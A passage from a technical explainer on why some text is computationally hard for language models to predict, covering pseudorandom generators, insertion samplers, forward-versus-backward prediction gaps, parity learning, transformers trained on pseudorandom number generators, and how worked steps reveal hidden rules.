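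Private state matters when it holds something the text doesn't determine, such as a random choice. Anything a model could recompute from the text doesn't count as private state, including the results of earlier calculations that transformers store to save time.

Arnon and colleagues prove that a sampler without state can replace one with k bits of state, at a cost of about 2ᵏ times the computation. Before each token, the replacement has to work out which private states fit the text so far:

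1. It runs the original sampler's first step m times and keeps the states from the runs that wrote the right first token.
2. It draws m states from that list, runs the second step on each, and again keeps the states from the runs that wrote the right token.
3. It continues to the end of the text so far, draws one state from the last list, and uses it to write the next token.

Each draw also gives every state a small chance, in case the list has missed one. Using m = 4n²V2ᵏ/δ runs is enough to keep the extra loss to at most δ bits for a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens.

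A generator that stretches a seed of k = 10 bits to 1,000 bits has only 1,024 possible seeds, so a sampler without state can try them all before each bit and discard those that don't fit the text so far. Each bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds. Roughly one wrong seed is left after 10 bits, and after 20 bits a wrong seed remains in only about one text in a thousand. If the sampler sets the probability of a 1 to the share of remaining seeds that would produce a 1, its total loss is 10 bits, which is the entropy. The general method would need about 8 billion runs at each step for δ = 1, because it also has to work for samplers whose state changes at random.

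With k = 128 there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. If the generator is secure, there is no feasible shortcut, so a sampler without state can do little better than choosing each bit at random. Its loss is about 1,000 bits, while the entropy of the text is 128 bits.

Arnon and colleagues show that a replacement can't avoid the factor of 2ᵏ if it estimates the distribution of states from independent samples. Any such method needs at least 3 × 2ᵏ/8 samples to get within a quarter of a bit, or 384 for k = 10. Their proof groups the states into pairs and flips a hidden coin for each pair to decide which of its two states can occur, so a sample reveals the coin flip only for its own pair. The proof doesn't rule out a faster method that studies the original sampler's code.

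If k grows no faster than log n, 2ᵏ is at most polynomial in n and the replacement is efficient. The pseudoentropy limits therefore also apply to samplers with a small private state.

Private memory helps a model write such pages but not predict pages that somebody else wrote, because the model's own seed is unrelated to the seed used to generate those pages. A phrase the model draws privately is likewise unrelated to a real hash page.

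### Inserting tokens anywhere

An insertional sampler, such as the Insertion Transformer (Stern et al., 2019), can place each new token anywhere in the text written so far. The sampler has no private state, because each step depends only on the current text. But it can write x first and then insert f(x) in front of it, or write two primes and then insert their product in front of them.

In these examples, writing from right to left would work just as well. Arnon and colleagues also construct a pseudorandom generator whose output an insertional sampler can write efficiently even though no fixed order works. The construction uses an ordinary generator G that stretches t bits to 2t² bits:

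1. Write t² random bits in t groups of t. Each group gives one bit of a seed, according to whether it contains an odd or even number of ones.
2. Append the output of G on that seed, rereading the groups to recompute the seed for each bit.
3. Next to each of the original t² bits, insert a new random bit, before or after it at random.

The last step hides the seed. Suppose a group of three bits is 101, which has an even number of ones, and the insertions turn it into 11 01 10. A reader can tell that the first original bit was 1. The other two could each have been 0 or 1, so the number of ones is equally likely to have been odd or even. A group reveals its seed bit only if both bits match in every pair, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵗ.

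For t = 128, the finished text has 65,536 bits but at most 49,152 bits of entropy. If G is secure at this size, an efficient predictor has a loss of about 65,536 bits in any fixed order. Insertion avoids this limit because the bits arrive in a random order that the finished text doesn't record. But insertion doesn't make the finished text's probability any easier to compute. Most strings of that length can never occur, so anyone who could efficiently compute a string's probability could tell the generator's output from random bits.

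Arnon and colleagues also prove a version of the pseudoentropy theorem for insertion. A source has an efficient insertional sampler with small excess loss if and only if its insertional pseudoentropy gap is small. The definition requires there to be convincing high-entropy substitutes for every way of building the text one token at a time, because a sampler can choose the easiest way.

### A source that defeats insertion

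Some sources defeat insertion even though an ordinary program can sample them quickly. Arnon and colleagues construct one with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are together. A simplified version has two tokens. Draw large random numbers x and r, and print the tokens

(r + x, f(x)) and (r + 2x, f(x)),

where the additions are modulo a large prime. The difference between the two sums is x, but either sum alone is a uniformly random number that gives no information about x. Whichever token the sampler writes first, the text then contains f(x) and nothing else about x. To write the other token correctly, the sampler has to recover x from f(x). An ordinary program simply remembers x.

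The full construction spreads an x of t² bits over 2t tokens, any t of which determine f(x) but reveal nothing about x. It needs a one-way function that resists much larger attacks than the usual definition requires. It also needs an enormous vocabulary, with about 137 billion possible tokens for a 256-bit x, compared with 50,257 in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Arnon and colleagues don't know whether a source with a small vocabulary could defeat insertion too.

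The table shows which kinds of efficient sampler can write each source, assuming suitable one-way functions exist.

| Source | Left to right | Best fixed order | Insertion | Enough private memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x), then x | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pseudorandom text with inserted bits | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secret shares of x, with f(x) | No | No | No | Yes |

### Reasoning before an answer

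Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The reasoning gives the model more computation, along with notes it can refer back to.

Writing out intermediate steps is enough when the missing computation is long but feasible. Computing the SHA-256 hash of a short text takes 64 rounds of simple operations, which a model can write out one after another. A model can also factor a product of small primes by trial division. If the primes have four digits, there are 1,061 candidates, and testing them all takes about 21,000 tokens at 20 tokens per division. For ten-digit primes, there are about 404 million candidates, which would take about 8 billion tokens. Faster methods would work for larger primes, but not for very large ones.

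Reasoning cannot make a one-way function easy to invert. A model that reasons for a polynomial number of steps and then answers is an efficient algorithm, and a one-way function is by definition hard for every efficient algorithm to invert. The limits that Arnon and colleagues prove hold even when the model can do any polynomial amount of computation for each token.

Hidden reasoning can still help a model write hash pages of its own. It can choose 128 random bits and compute their hash in its notes, then print the hash followed by the bits. This works only if the model still has the notes when it reaches the second half of the page. Visible notes can also let a model write tokens out of order. Yang and colleagues, whom Arnon and colleagues cite, had a left-to-right model write each token with its position, then used a separate program to put the tokens in order.

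Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse", a failure in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't supply A when asked about B. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had learned when asked directly but 74% when asked in reverse, and that 12 of the 13 models tested did worse in reverse. The reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the models had the knowledge but struggled to retrieve it. Letting the models think first narrowed the gap. A model can propose a few names and recognise the right one, so answering a reverse question is much closer to trying a short list of primes than to inverting a hash.

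### Predicting real text backwards

The chain rule works in any order, so a text has the same entropy read backwards as forwards. If one model learns to predict the next token and an identical network learns to predict the previous one, any difference between their losses is a difference in excess loss. Researchers can measure this difference without knowing the entropy.

Claude Shannon compared forward and backward prediction in 1951 using human guessers, who found backward prediction much harder but scored only slightly worse at it. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison with language models. They trained pairs of transformers with 405 million parameters on about 27 billion tokens of web text, in windows of 256 tokens. The backward model's loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French, a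 gap of about 0.03 and 0.11 bits per token, or 8 and 27 bits per window. Since the forward model's excess loss can't be negative, the backward model's excess loss must be at least as large as this gap.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that forward models predicted text better than backward models in all 11 languages they tried. The gap grew with the length of the window and usually with the size of the network. In English, the backward model was 0.33% better at 4.9 million parameters, but the forward model took the lead as the networks grew. In Vietnamese, the gap rose from 1.67% at 405 million parameters to 2.81% at 1.6 billion. Two older kinds of recurrent network had smaller gaps, which also favoured the forward model once the networks were large enough. Rebuilding the tokenizer on reversed French and Greek text had almost no effect on the gap.

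To explain how such a gap could arise, they trained models on 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000, smaller first, followed by their product. The losses, converted to bits, were as follows.

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal forward predictor | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 25.4 |
| Trained forward model | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 32.0 |
| Ideal backward predictor | 0 | 0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
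| Trained backward model | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 43.3 |

The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward model got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product, but it could divide almost perfectly once it had that prime. These products are small enough to factor with fewer than 10,000 trial divisions, so an efficient backward predictor exists. The experiment therefore shows what a particular network failed to learn. The cryptographic limit would apply only with much larger primes.

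For ordinary language, Papadopoulos and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't need one-way functions. Suppose four bits y₁ to y₄ depend on four bits x₁ to x₄ like this, with addition modulo 2:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄.

Each y depends on at most two of the x's, but going backwards, x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ depends on all four y's. Rules that are simple in one direction are often more complicated in the other. The argument is that people can teach each other only those changes to a language that are simple enough to learn going forwards, so languages come to favour that direction. In experiments, transformers learned simpler rules of this kind more easily and adapted to small changes slightly faster in the simple direction. The account is plausible, but these experiments used only artificial languages.

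### Replications and disputes

Two later studies found the same gap. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models of three sizes on forward, backward and scrambled text from neuroscience papers. They wanted to correct flaws in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), by three of the same researchers. That study had used a different tokenizer for each direction and omitted the token that marks the start of a text. With these flaws corrected, the forward models still had slightly lower losses, and the difference was clearer in larger models. In *LEDOM* (2025), Yin, Cheng and colleagues compared much larger forward and backward models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens. The backward models learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

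Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They trained a network with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture on text in both directions and found nearly identical loss curves. More than half of the texts were easier to predict in reverse. The similar curves are weak evidence against the gap, since a difference of under 1% in English would be hard to see on them. Luo and colleagues also object to the study's comparison of the two losses at each point in a text, because it leaves out the first and last tokens. The forward model is then not scored on the first token and the backward model is not scored on the last, so the lowest possible total loss may differ between them.

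*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that training on log loss favors neither forward nor backward text. The lowest possible loss is the same in both directions, but getting close to it can be harder in one direction.

Other studies score a text and its reversal with the same forward-trained model. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (Taguchi, 2026) distinguishes this from training a second model on reversed text. When the tokens are reversed, the score mostly reflects broken grammar. Even when only the sentences are reordered, Taguchi attributes just 8% to 15% of the typical effect to causal order. These scores therefore can't confirm or refute the gap between models trained separately on forward and reversed text.

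The cause of that gap is less clear. Luo and colleagues attribute it to a bias in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other tokens. They say it favours tokens that are very near or very far away. But their forward and backward models had similar attention patterns, so this explains the much higher loss on scrambled text better than the small gap between directions. They also reject the factoring explanation, because such experiments reverse the logic of a problem instead of its tokens. That objection applies to *Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which compared "p × q = m" with "m = p × q". It doesn't seem to apply to Papadopoulos's experiment, in which the backward model read the same strings from the end. The objection also doesn't matter much, since rearranging the parts of an equation leaves its entropy unchanged.

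One direction can also be harder to learn than the other when there is no function to invert, only a list to memorise. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) paired 40,000 random strings with 8,000 others, five to one. A transformer's excess loss was 1.7 bits higher on the backward task, predicting the 40,000 strings from the 8,000, than on the forward task. For a simpler network, the gap was 0.3 bits. Sahasrabudhe attributes the transformer's larger gap to its design. But the backward task has five times as many different answers to memorise, which could explain much of the gap, and the gap vanished when the strings matched one to one. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a related task, where the backward version included a clue that picked out the right answer. The forward version took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long to learn,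 although each result came from a single training run.

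## Whether training finds a rule that could be computed

When a text gives a hash before its random input, no efficient predictor does well on the input. For other texts, an excellent efficient predictor exists, but training may never find it. Suppose a factory prints a random 128-bit serial number on each product, followed by a 128-bit check code computed from the serial number and a secret 128-bit key that is the same for every product. A model with the key in its parameters could predict each code with no loss. If the factory's function is secure, a model trained on a list of the pairs would have a loss of about 128 bits on every new code, no matter how long the list is.

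Two lines of the list almost certainly determine the key, because there are only 2¹²⁸ keys and a wrong one has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing the codes on both lines. The difficulty is finding it. Someone who knew the key could avoid the search by writing the key into the model, but this would not work for hash pages, because each has a new random input.

### Functions that nobody can learn from examples

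Cryptographers call the factory's function a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key can compute it efficiently, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are all independent coin flips, even if the algorithm can query the function at any input. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) builds such functions from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed.

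Their construction is a branching tree with the key at the top. The generator stretches the 128-bit key to 256 bits. The first half goes to the left branch and the second half to the right, and each half is then stretched and split in the same way at every later branching. To compute the function, one follows the input bits down the tree, going left for each 0 and right for each 1. A 128-bit input takes 128 runs of the generator, although the whole tree would have 2¹²⁸ endpoints.

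The proof replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. If a test could distinguish the original function from a random one, it would also have to distinguish the versions before and after the replacement at some level. It could then distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which contradicts the assumption about the generator.

Goldreich and colleagues also describe an exam in which a learner queries the function at inputs of its choice, then picks a new input as the exam question. It receives either the correct output or a random string, with equal chances, and must determine which. They prove that the function passes every other efficient test of randomness if and only if no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing in this exam. A language model in training is at a disadvantage compared with these learners because it can't choose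 its examples.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defines a class of rules as learnable if some efficient algorithm, given examples, very probably finds a rule that is right on nearly all new ones. It concludes that a cipher that stays secure when an attacker can obtain encryptions of any chosen message is easy to compute but not learnable. The obstacle is computing time, since a polynomial number of examples is enough for any rule with a small circuit if the learner has exponential time, as Servedio (2025) notes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

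This limit applies to every efficient training method. As Goldberg and colleagues explain, one can run any proposed learner on an unknown function and check the learner's predictions on new inputs. If the function is truly random, its values on those inputs are unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so the predictions are no better than chance. A learner that did better on the keyed function would therefore distinguish it from a random one, and so break it.

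### Unlimited examples of a secret rule

More training text doesn't help either, and public-key encryption shows this most clearly. Anyone can encrypt messages with a public key, but only its owner can decrypt them. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* treats a learning algorithm as the eavesdropper. The algorithm can encrypt any number of messages and pair each result with its original, so it has unlimited examples of decryption. If it could learn to decrypt from them, the cipher would be insecure. Likewise, in Christiano's game of encrypted rock-paper-scissors, a player who studied a billion earlier rounds under the same key would have no data they couldn't have produced alone.

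A toy version of the RSA cipher shows how simple the unlearnable rule can be. Take the public number 55, which is 5 × 11, and encrypt a message by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 55. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. Decryption raises 13 to the 27th power, and working out the exponent 27 requires the primes 5 and 11. The usual method is repeated squaring:

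| Power of 13 | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 8th | 16th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 55 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 31 |
| Needed for the 27th power? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Multiplying 13, 4, 36 and 31 and taking the remainder gives 7 again. Kearns and Valiant noticed that the page could print the whole row of remainders, since anyone can compute them from 13 and 55. The learner then only has to find which numbers in the row to multiply. With numbers of realistic size, a Boolean formula of modest length can express this rule, but if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can predict even slightly better than chance. They proved similar results for finite automata and for shallow threshold circuits, which they describe as simplified neural networks.

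### Parity

A secret selection is much easier to find if the rule adds bits instead of multiplying remainders. A parity page contains n random bits followed by a label that is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. In an example with four pages and n = 4, the unknowns are s₁ to s₄, where sᵢ is 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if it isn't. Each page gives an equation in these unknowns, with addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0.

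| Bits | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |

Adding the last two equations cancels s₃ and s₄ and leaves s₂ = 0. The first equation then gives s₁ = 1, the second gives s₃ = 1, and the third gives s₄ = 1, so the secret positions are the first, third and fourth. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes roughly n³ steps. For n = 100 it needs little more than a hundred pages and about a million steps, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible secret sets.

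Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss and then adjusts all of them slightly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove that for parity these estimates contain almost no information about the secret. Write the label as h(x) = ±1 and the network's output as p(x). With a squared loss, the secret affects the gradient for a parameter w only through

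E[ h(x) × ∂p(x)/∂w ],

which is the correlation between the label and the output's sensitivity to w. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated ones, and its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most G², where G is the typical size of the sensitivity. The average squared signal is therefore at most G²/2ⁿ.

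With n = 30, the typical signal is at most about G/33,000. The sampling error of an average over N examples shrinks as 1/√N, so a learner would need about a billion examples to detect that signal. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with n around 30, a network that could represent every parity did no better than guessing.

Gaussian elimination succeeds because it combines the labels of individual examples instead of averaging over them. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, discuss a class of algorithms that receive only approximate averages over the data. No efficient algorithm in this class can learn parity, but gradient descent need not belong to the class. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), gradient descent with small batches can learn parities in polynomial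 time from a carefully constructed starting network. The theorem on weak signals is therefore strong evidence about ordinary training, but it doesn't apply to every form of gradient descent.

Learning can also be difficult without bad local optima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped model that can represent parity and in which no bad local optima obstruct learning. When the model has half learned the rule, a downhill path always exists, but it starts out extremely flat and gets flatter as n grows.

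A parity is much harder to learn when it depends on more secret positions. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that many kinds of network learn a parity of k bits out of n in roughly n^O(k) steps. Their accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps. During the flat stretch, training gradually strengthens the weights on the right positions, but this doesn't show up in the loss or the error rate, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that a network will never learn a rule.

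Uniformly random bits are also the hardest case. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) points out that unbalanced inputs reveal which positions affect the label. Suppose each bit has a 10% chance of being 1 and the label is the parity of five of them. When one of those five is 1, the label is 1 about 70% of the time, compared with 30% when it is 0. For any other bit, the label is 1 about 34% of the time either way. A learner can therefore identify the five bits one by one. Ordinary text is rarely uniform, so such rules should usually be easier to learn from it than from uniformly random bits.

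### What noise adds

Now suppose that a tenth of the labels are wrong. A wrong label on the third page above would turn s₃ + s₄ = 0 into s₃ + s₄ = 1, and the same calculation would give the second and fourth positions as the secret. Longer calculations suffer more. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of m labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ᵐ/2.

At η = 10%, a sum of two labels is right 82% of the time, a sum of eight 58%, and a sum of fifty 50.0007%. Gaussian elimination on 100 bits typically sums about fifty labels for each position, so its answers are barely better than chance.

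Blum and colleagues found a way to add fewer examples together. For 100 bits, they split each example into four blocks of 25. They group a very large number of examples by their last block and, within each group, add one example to each of the others, which sets that block to zero. Repeating this for the third and second blocks leaves examples that are each a sum of eight originals and have ones only in the first 25 bits. A sum whose only 1 is in the first position gives the correct value of s₁ 58% of the time, and a majority vote over repetitions with new examples makes the answer nearly certain. Each repetition needs about 134 million examples. In general the method takes 2^O(n/log n) time, which is less than trying every set but still grows faster than any polynomial.

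A predictor that uses the secret positions has an average loss of 0.47 bits per noisy label, compared with 1 bit for one that doesn't.

### Noisy parity in a small hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model generates text from a hidden state that changes at random at each step, and each symbol depends only on the current state. If one knows all the probabilities, prediction is easy. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the standard method, the forward recursion, as its benchmark for the best possible prediction. After each symbol, the recursion raises the probability of the states that were likely to produce it, then computes the probability of each possible next state.

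Noisy parity fits into a hidden Markov model with only four states, as Mossel and Roch note in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*. The state consists of the bit being printed and the running parity of the secret positions so far, with transition rules that depend on the position in the text. For example, with the secret positions from before, the running parity of a page that begins 1101 is 1 after the first bit. It stays at 1 after the second bit, which isn't in a secret position, and after the third, which is 0. The fourth bit changes it to 0, so the label will be 0 with a probability of 90%. Someone who knows the model needs to remember only one bit to predict the label, but learning to predict it from the pages alone is the noisy parity problem.

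Mossel and Roch also give an efficient learning algorithm for hidden Markov models whose transition matrices are far enough from singular, a condition that the parity model violates. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) studies learners that can choose the beginning of a text and see fresh samples of what follows, and shows that noisy parity meets the conditions for its learning method. Intuitively, such a learner can flip one bit at the start, draw many labels for each version, and check whether the most common label changes. Even learners of this kind cannot efficiently learn pseudorandom functions.

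A low average loss is much easier to reach than a good prediction of the label. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan et al., 2016) proves that a predictor using only a short window of recent symbols can come close to the best possible average loss on any hidden Markov model with a limited number of states. In a model with n states, the state at the start of the window carries at most log₂ n bits of information from before the window, so knowing it saves a predictor at most log₂ n bits over the whole window. For four states and a window of 100 symbols, that is at most 2 bits in total, or 0.02 bits per symbol.

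This guarantee doesn't contradict the hardness of noisy parity, because it covers only the average loss per symbol. On a page of 100 random bits and a label, predicting without the rule adds 0.53 bits to the total loss, or about 0.005 bits per symbol. A model can therefore have nearly optimal loss on such pages without learning anything about the one rule they contain.

A learner still has to estimate how likely each symbol is to follow each window. With two symbols, there are about a million possible windows of length 20. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm whose excess loss on hidden Markov models shrinks to zero as the text gets longer, but more slowly than that of the best method with no limit on computing time.

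### Training on pseudorandom numbers

Researchers have tested transformers on generators that are weaker than cryptographic ones. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 0, it prints

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then starts again. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on values of a and c that had not appeared in training. The networks had to work out each new rule from the numbers in front of them. For m = 2,048, a network with one layer and one attention head was enough. With m fixed, training succeeded up to m = 2³².

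The trained network uses a pattern in the binary digits and doesn't seem to work out a and c and apply the formula. When m is a power of two and the sequence visits every number, the last binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the last two digits every 4, and the last three every 8. In the sequence above, each number therefore differs by 8 from the one eight places earlier: 0 and 8, 3 and 11, 2 and 10, 13 and 5. The network looks back by the largest power of two that fits, copies the digits that must be the same, and uses other earlier numbers to predict the rest.

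Several observations support this account. Accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on. The network's internal representations grouped numbers by their remainders after division by 2 and 4. When Tao and colleagues blocked all attention except to the most attended position, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. During training, the networks first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the window and only later learned the rule for longer ones.

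The task needed at least three layers when m also varied and the test used new values. In this setting, one attention head estimated m from the largest number so far in the sequence. Replacing that head's output with its output for m = 1,024 often made the network predict numbers below 1,024.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. These run the same formula on a hidden number but print only a scrambled, shortened version of it. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, is one of them. In the main variant, the generator combines the two halves of the hidden number into one number half as long, rotates its bits by an amount that depends on the hidden number's top bits, and prints the result.

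| Generator | Largest m | Layers | Growth in the earlier numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, m fixed | 2³² | 2 | about m^(1/4) |
| Linear, new values of m | 2¹⁶ | 6 | m^0.24 to m^0.33, for 60% accuracy |
| Permuted, m fixed | 2²² | 4 | about √m/2, for 90% accuracy |

The largest permuted case used 52 million parameters and about 5 billion tokens. At m = 2¹⁶, networks trained on one type of generator were almost perfect after 128 outputs. When a simpler generator revealed only the top bit of its hidden number, a network still reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output.

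Training from scratch failed at m = 2²⁰ and above. After 75,000 steps, the network predicted the 640th output correctly only 4% of the time. Starting from a network trained at m = 2¹⁸ solved the problem, and mixing in a small share of easier sequences, gradually reduced to zero, helped further. The networks trained at smaller m had learned to group outputs that are rotations of each other, such as 00010111 and 10001011. The same grouping works at larger m, which probably explains the head start. So the network had the capacity for the rule at larger m, but whether training found it depended on what the network was trained on first. Ordinary text contains many easy versions of hard tasks, so it may provide some of this help without anyone planning it.

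The learned methods are much better than brute force, but they don't match a mathematician. For a linear generator of the kind above with known m, three consecutive numbers determine a and c. From 0, 3, 2 we get c = 3 and 3a + 3 = 2 modulo 16, so a = 5. The networks need more numbers as m grows. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit hidden number, and if the √m/2 trend continued that far, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack published in 2020 that needs 64 outputs and at most 20,000 hours of processor time, though it relies on knowing the multiplier. Extrapolating from 22 bits to 128 is risky, and a larger network might find a better method. But on present evidence, training has not come close to finding a feasible attack on this generator, even though one is known.

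Constructing a transformer that computes a rule doesn't settle whether training would find that rule. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves, by specifying suitable parameters, that a transformer can simulate linear generators and the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. For parity, *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that design choices in constructions of this kind can't be used in training with standard gradient methods.

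Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work. The evidence on ciphers so far suggests that networks succeed only on weakened versions. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), a review, reports that neural networks have failed on ciphers in use. They had partial success against SIMON, a cipher that scrambles its input in at least 32 rounds, when it was cut to 13. Those networks learned to distinguish the output from random bits, which is easier than decrypting it, and data encrypted under related keys helped them.

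### Worked steps in the training text

Valiant suggested in 1984 that if only simple concepts are learnable directly, a teacher has to name the intermediate concepts and present them in a suitable order. This can help greatly with parity. Suppose the label is the parity of the bits at eight secret positions out of 100. A text could give the parities of four pairs of these bits, then combine them into two parities of four bits, and finally combine those into the label. Each of these seven steps depends on only two earlier values, so a learner has about 5,000 pairs to consider per step, instead of 186 billion possible sets of eight positions if the text gives only the label.

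The gradient is also far more informative, because there are many fewer candidate rules at each step. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) makes the same point with the conjecture that learning a parity of k bits out of n takes at least about n^(k−1) gradient steps. For n = 100, revealing one partial result would reduce a parity of three bits to a parity of two and cut the conjectured minimum from about 10,000 steps to about 100.

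*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that, without intermediate supervision, any finite-precision gradient-based method needs a very large number of steps to train a one-layer transformer to compute parity. It also proves that a single gradient update is enough if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the model sees the correct earlier steps during training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar gap with images. Each input was a set of small pictures of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of their directions. Networks that also received the direction of each line learned much faster. When each input contained enough pictures, networks without this information made no visible progress.

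A model that learns a task from worked steps may later be able to do it without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from worked steps and then, as training gradually removes them, learn to give the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the same process and proves that, without the steps, methods limited to a polynomial number of approximate gradients can stay close to chance. Since the same architecture can give the answer directly after training with steps, the obstacle to learning without them is finding the right parameters.

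These steps help because they reveal the secret a little at a time. A page that prints the parity of two secret bits makes those two positions easy to identify. The toy RSA cipher would also reveal its secret if its owner printed the running product during decryption, which is 13, 52, 2, 7. The step from 13 to 52 multiplies by 4, and the step from 52 to 2 multiplies by 36 and keeps the remainder, so 16, which comes between 4 and 36 in the list of repeated squares, was skipped. After the last step a reader knows the whole secret exponent. In the tree of Goldreich and colleagues, printing the two strings after the first branching would be just as revealing, because anyone who had both could compute every output without the key.

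Showing the steps doesn't help if they leave out the secret. The factory's list could explain how to combine a key with a serial number, and a model could learn that procedure perfectly, but it would still lack the 128-bit key. A writer could print the steps of the hash calculation on a hash page, but they begin with the input, so a predictor that has seen only the hash would have the same difficulty with the first step. Pages about large primes have the same problem, because the generator's only working is a multiplication that starts from the factors.

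## What a model learns in place of an intractable rule

A model has to assign a probability to every token, including tokens that follow a rule it can't compute. It predicts those tokens using whatever simpler regularities it has learned. This raises its loss a lot on a few pages but very little on average.

### A PIN and a random string

Suppose a page prints the SHA-256 hash of a random four-digit PIN and then the PIN. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so the entropy of the page is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. A model that treats the hash as 64 random hexadecimal digits and the PIN as four random decimal digits has a loss of 256 + 13.3 = 269.3 bits, which exceeds the entropy by 256 bits. The excess would be the same if the page used a random 128-bit string instead of a PIN, but removing it would take far more computation.

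| | Four-digit PIN | Random 128-bit string |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the page | 13.3 bits | 128 bits |
| Loss of a model that ignores the link | 269.3 bits | 384 bits |
| Excess loss | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| Hashes needed to remove the excess | 10,000 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Size of a table of all the hashes | 320 kilobytes | about 10⁴⁰ bytes |

A model that has memorised the table of PINs incurs its 13.3 bits of loss near the start of the hash. The first three characters add close to 4 bits each and leave two or three possible PINs. After the fifth character, only one PIN almost always remains, so the rest of the hash and the PIN add nothing to the loss. Even a partial table helps a lot. The first eight characters of every hash fit into 40 kilobytes, and a model that knows them has a loss of about 237 bits, nearly all of it on the other 56 characters.

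Memorising works because the same hashes recur. In a million such pages, each PIN appears about 100 times, whereas random 128-bit strings would almost certainly not repeat even in a trillion pages. Password systems prevent hashes from recurring by using a salt, a fresh random number that they store next to the hash and mix into the input. A new salt on every page makes memorising useless but doesn't lengthen the search. Anyone can still find the PIN by computing 10,000 hashes, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second. A language model would have to fit all that computation into its prediction of one token, so its loss on the PIN would probably remain at 13.3 bits.

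Kulveit's argument suggests that such pages matter little to training. If one page in 100,000 contains 100 bits that no feasible model can recover, and every page has 1,000 tokens, those bits add a millionth of a bit per token to the average loss. A developer might not notice if a model learned to recover those bits, since a test set of 10,000 pages has about a 90% chance of containing no such page.

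### What a low loss does guarantee

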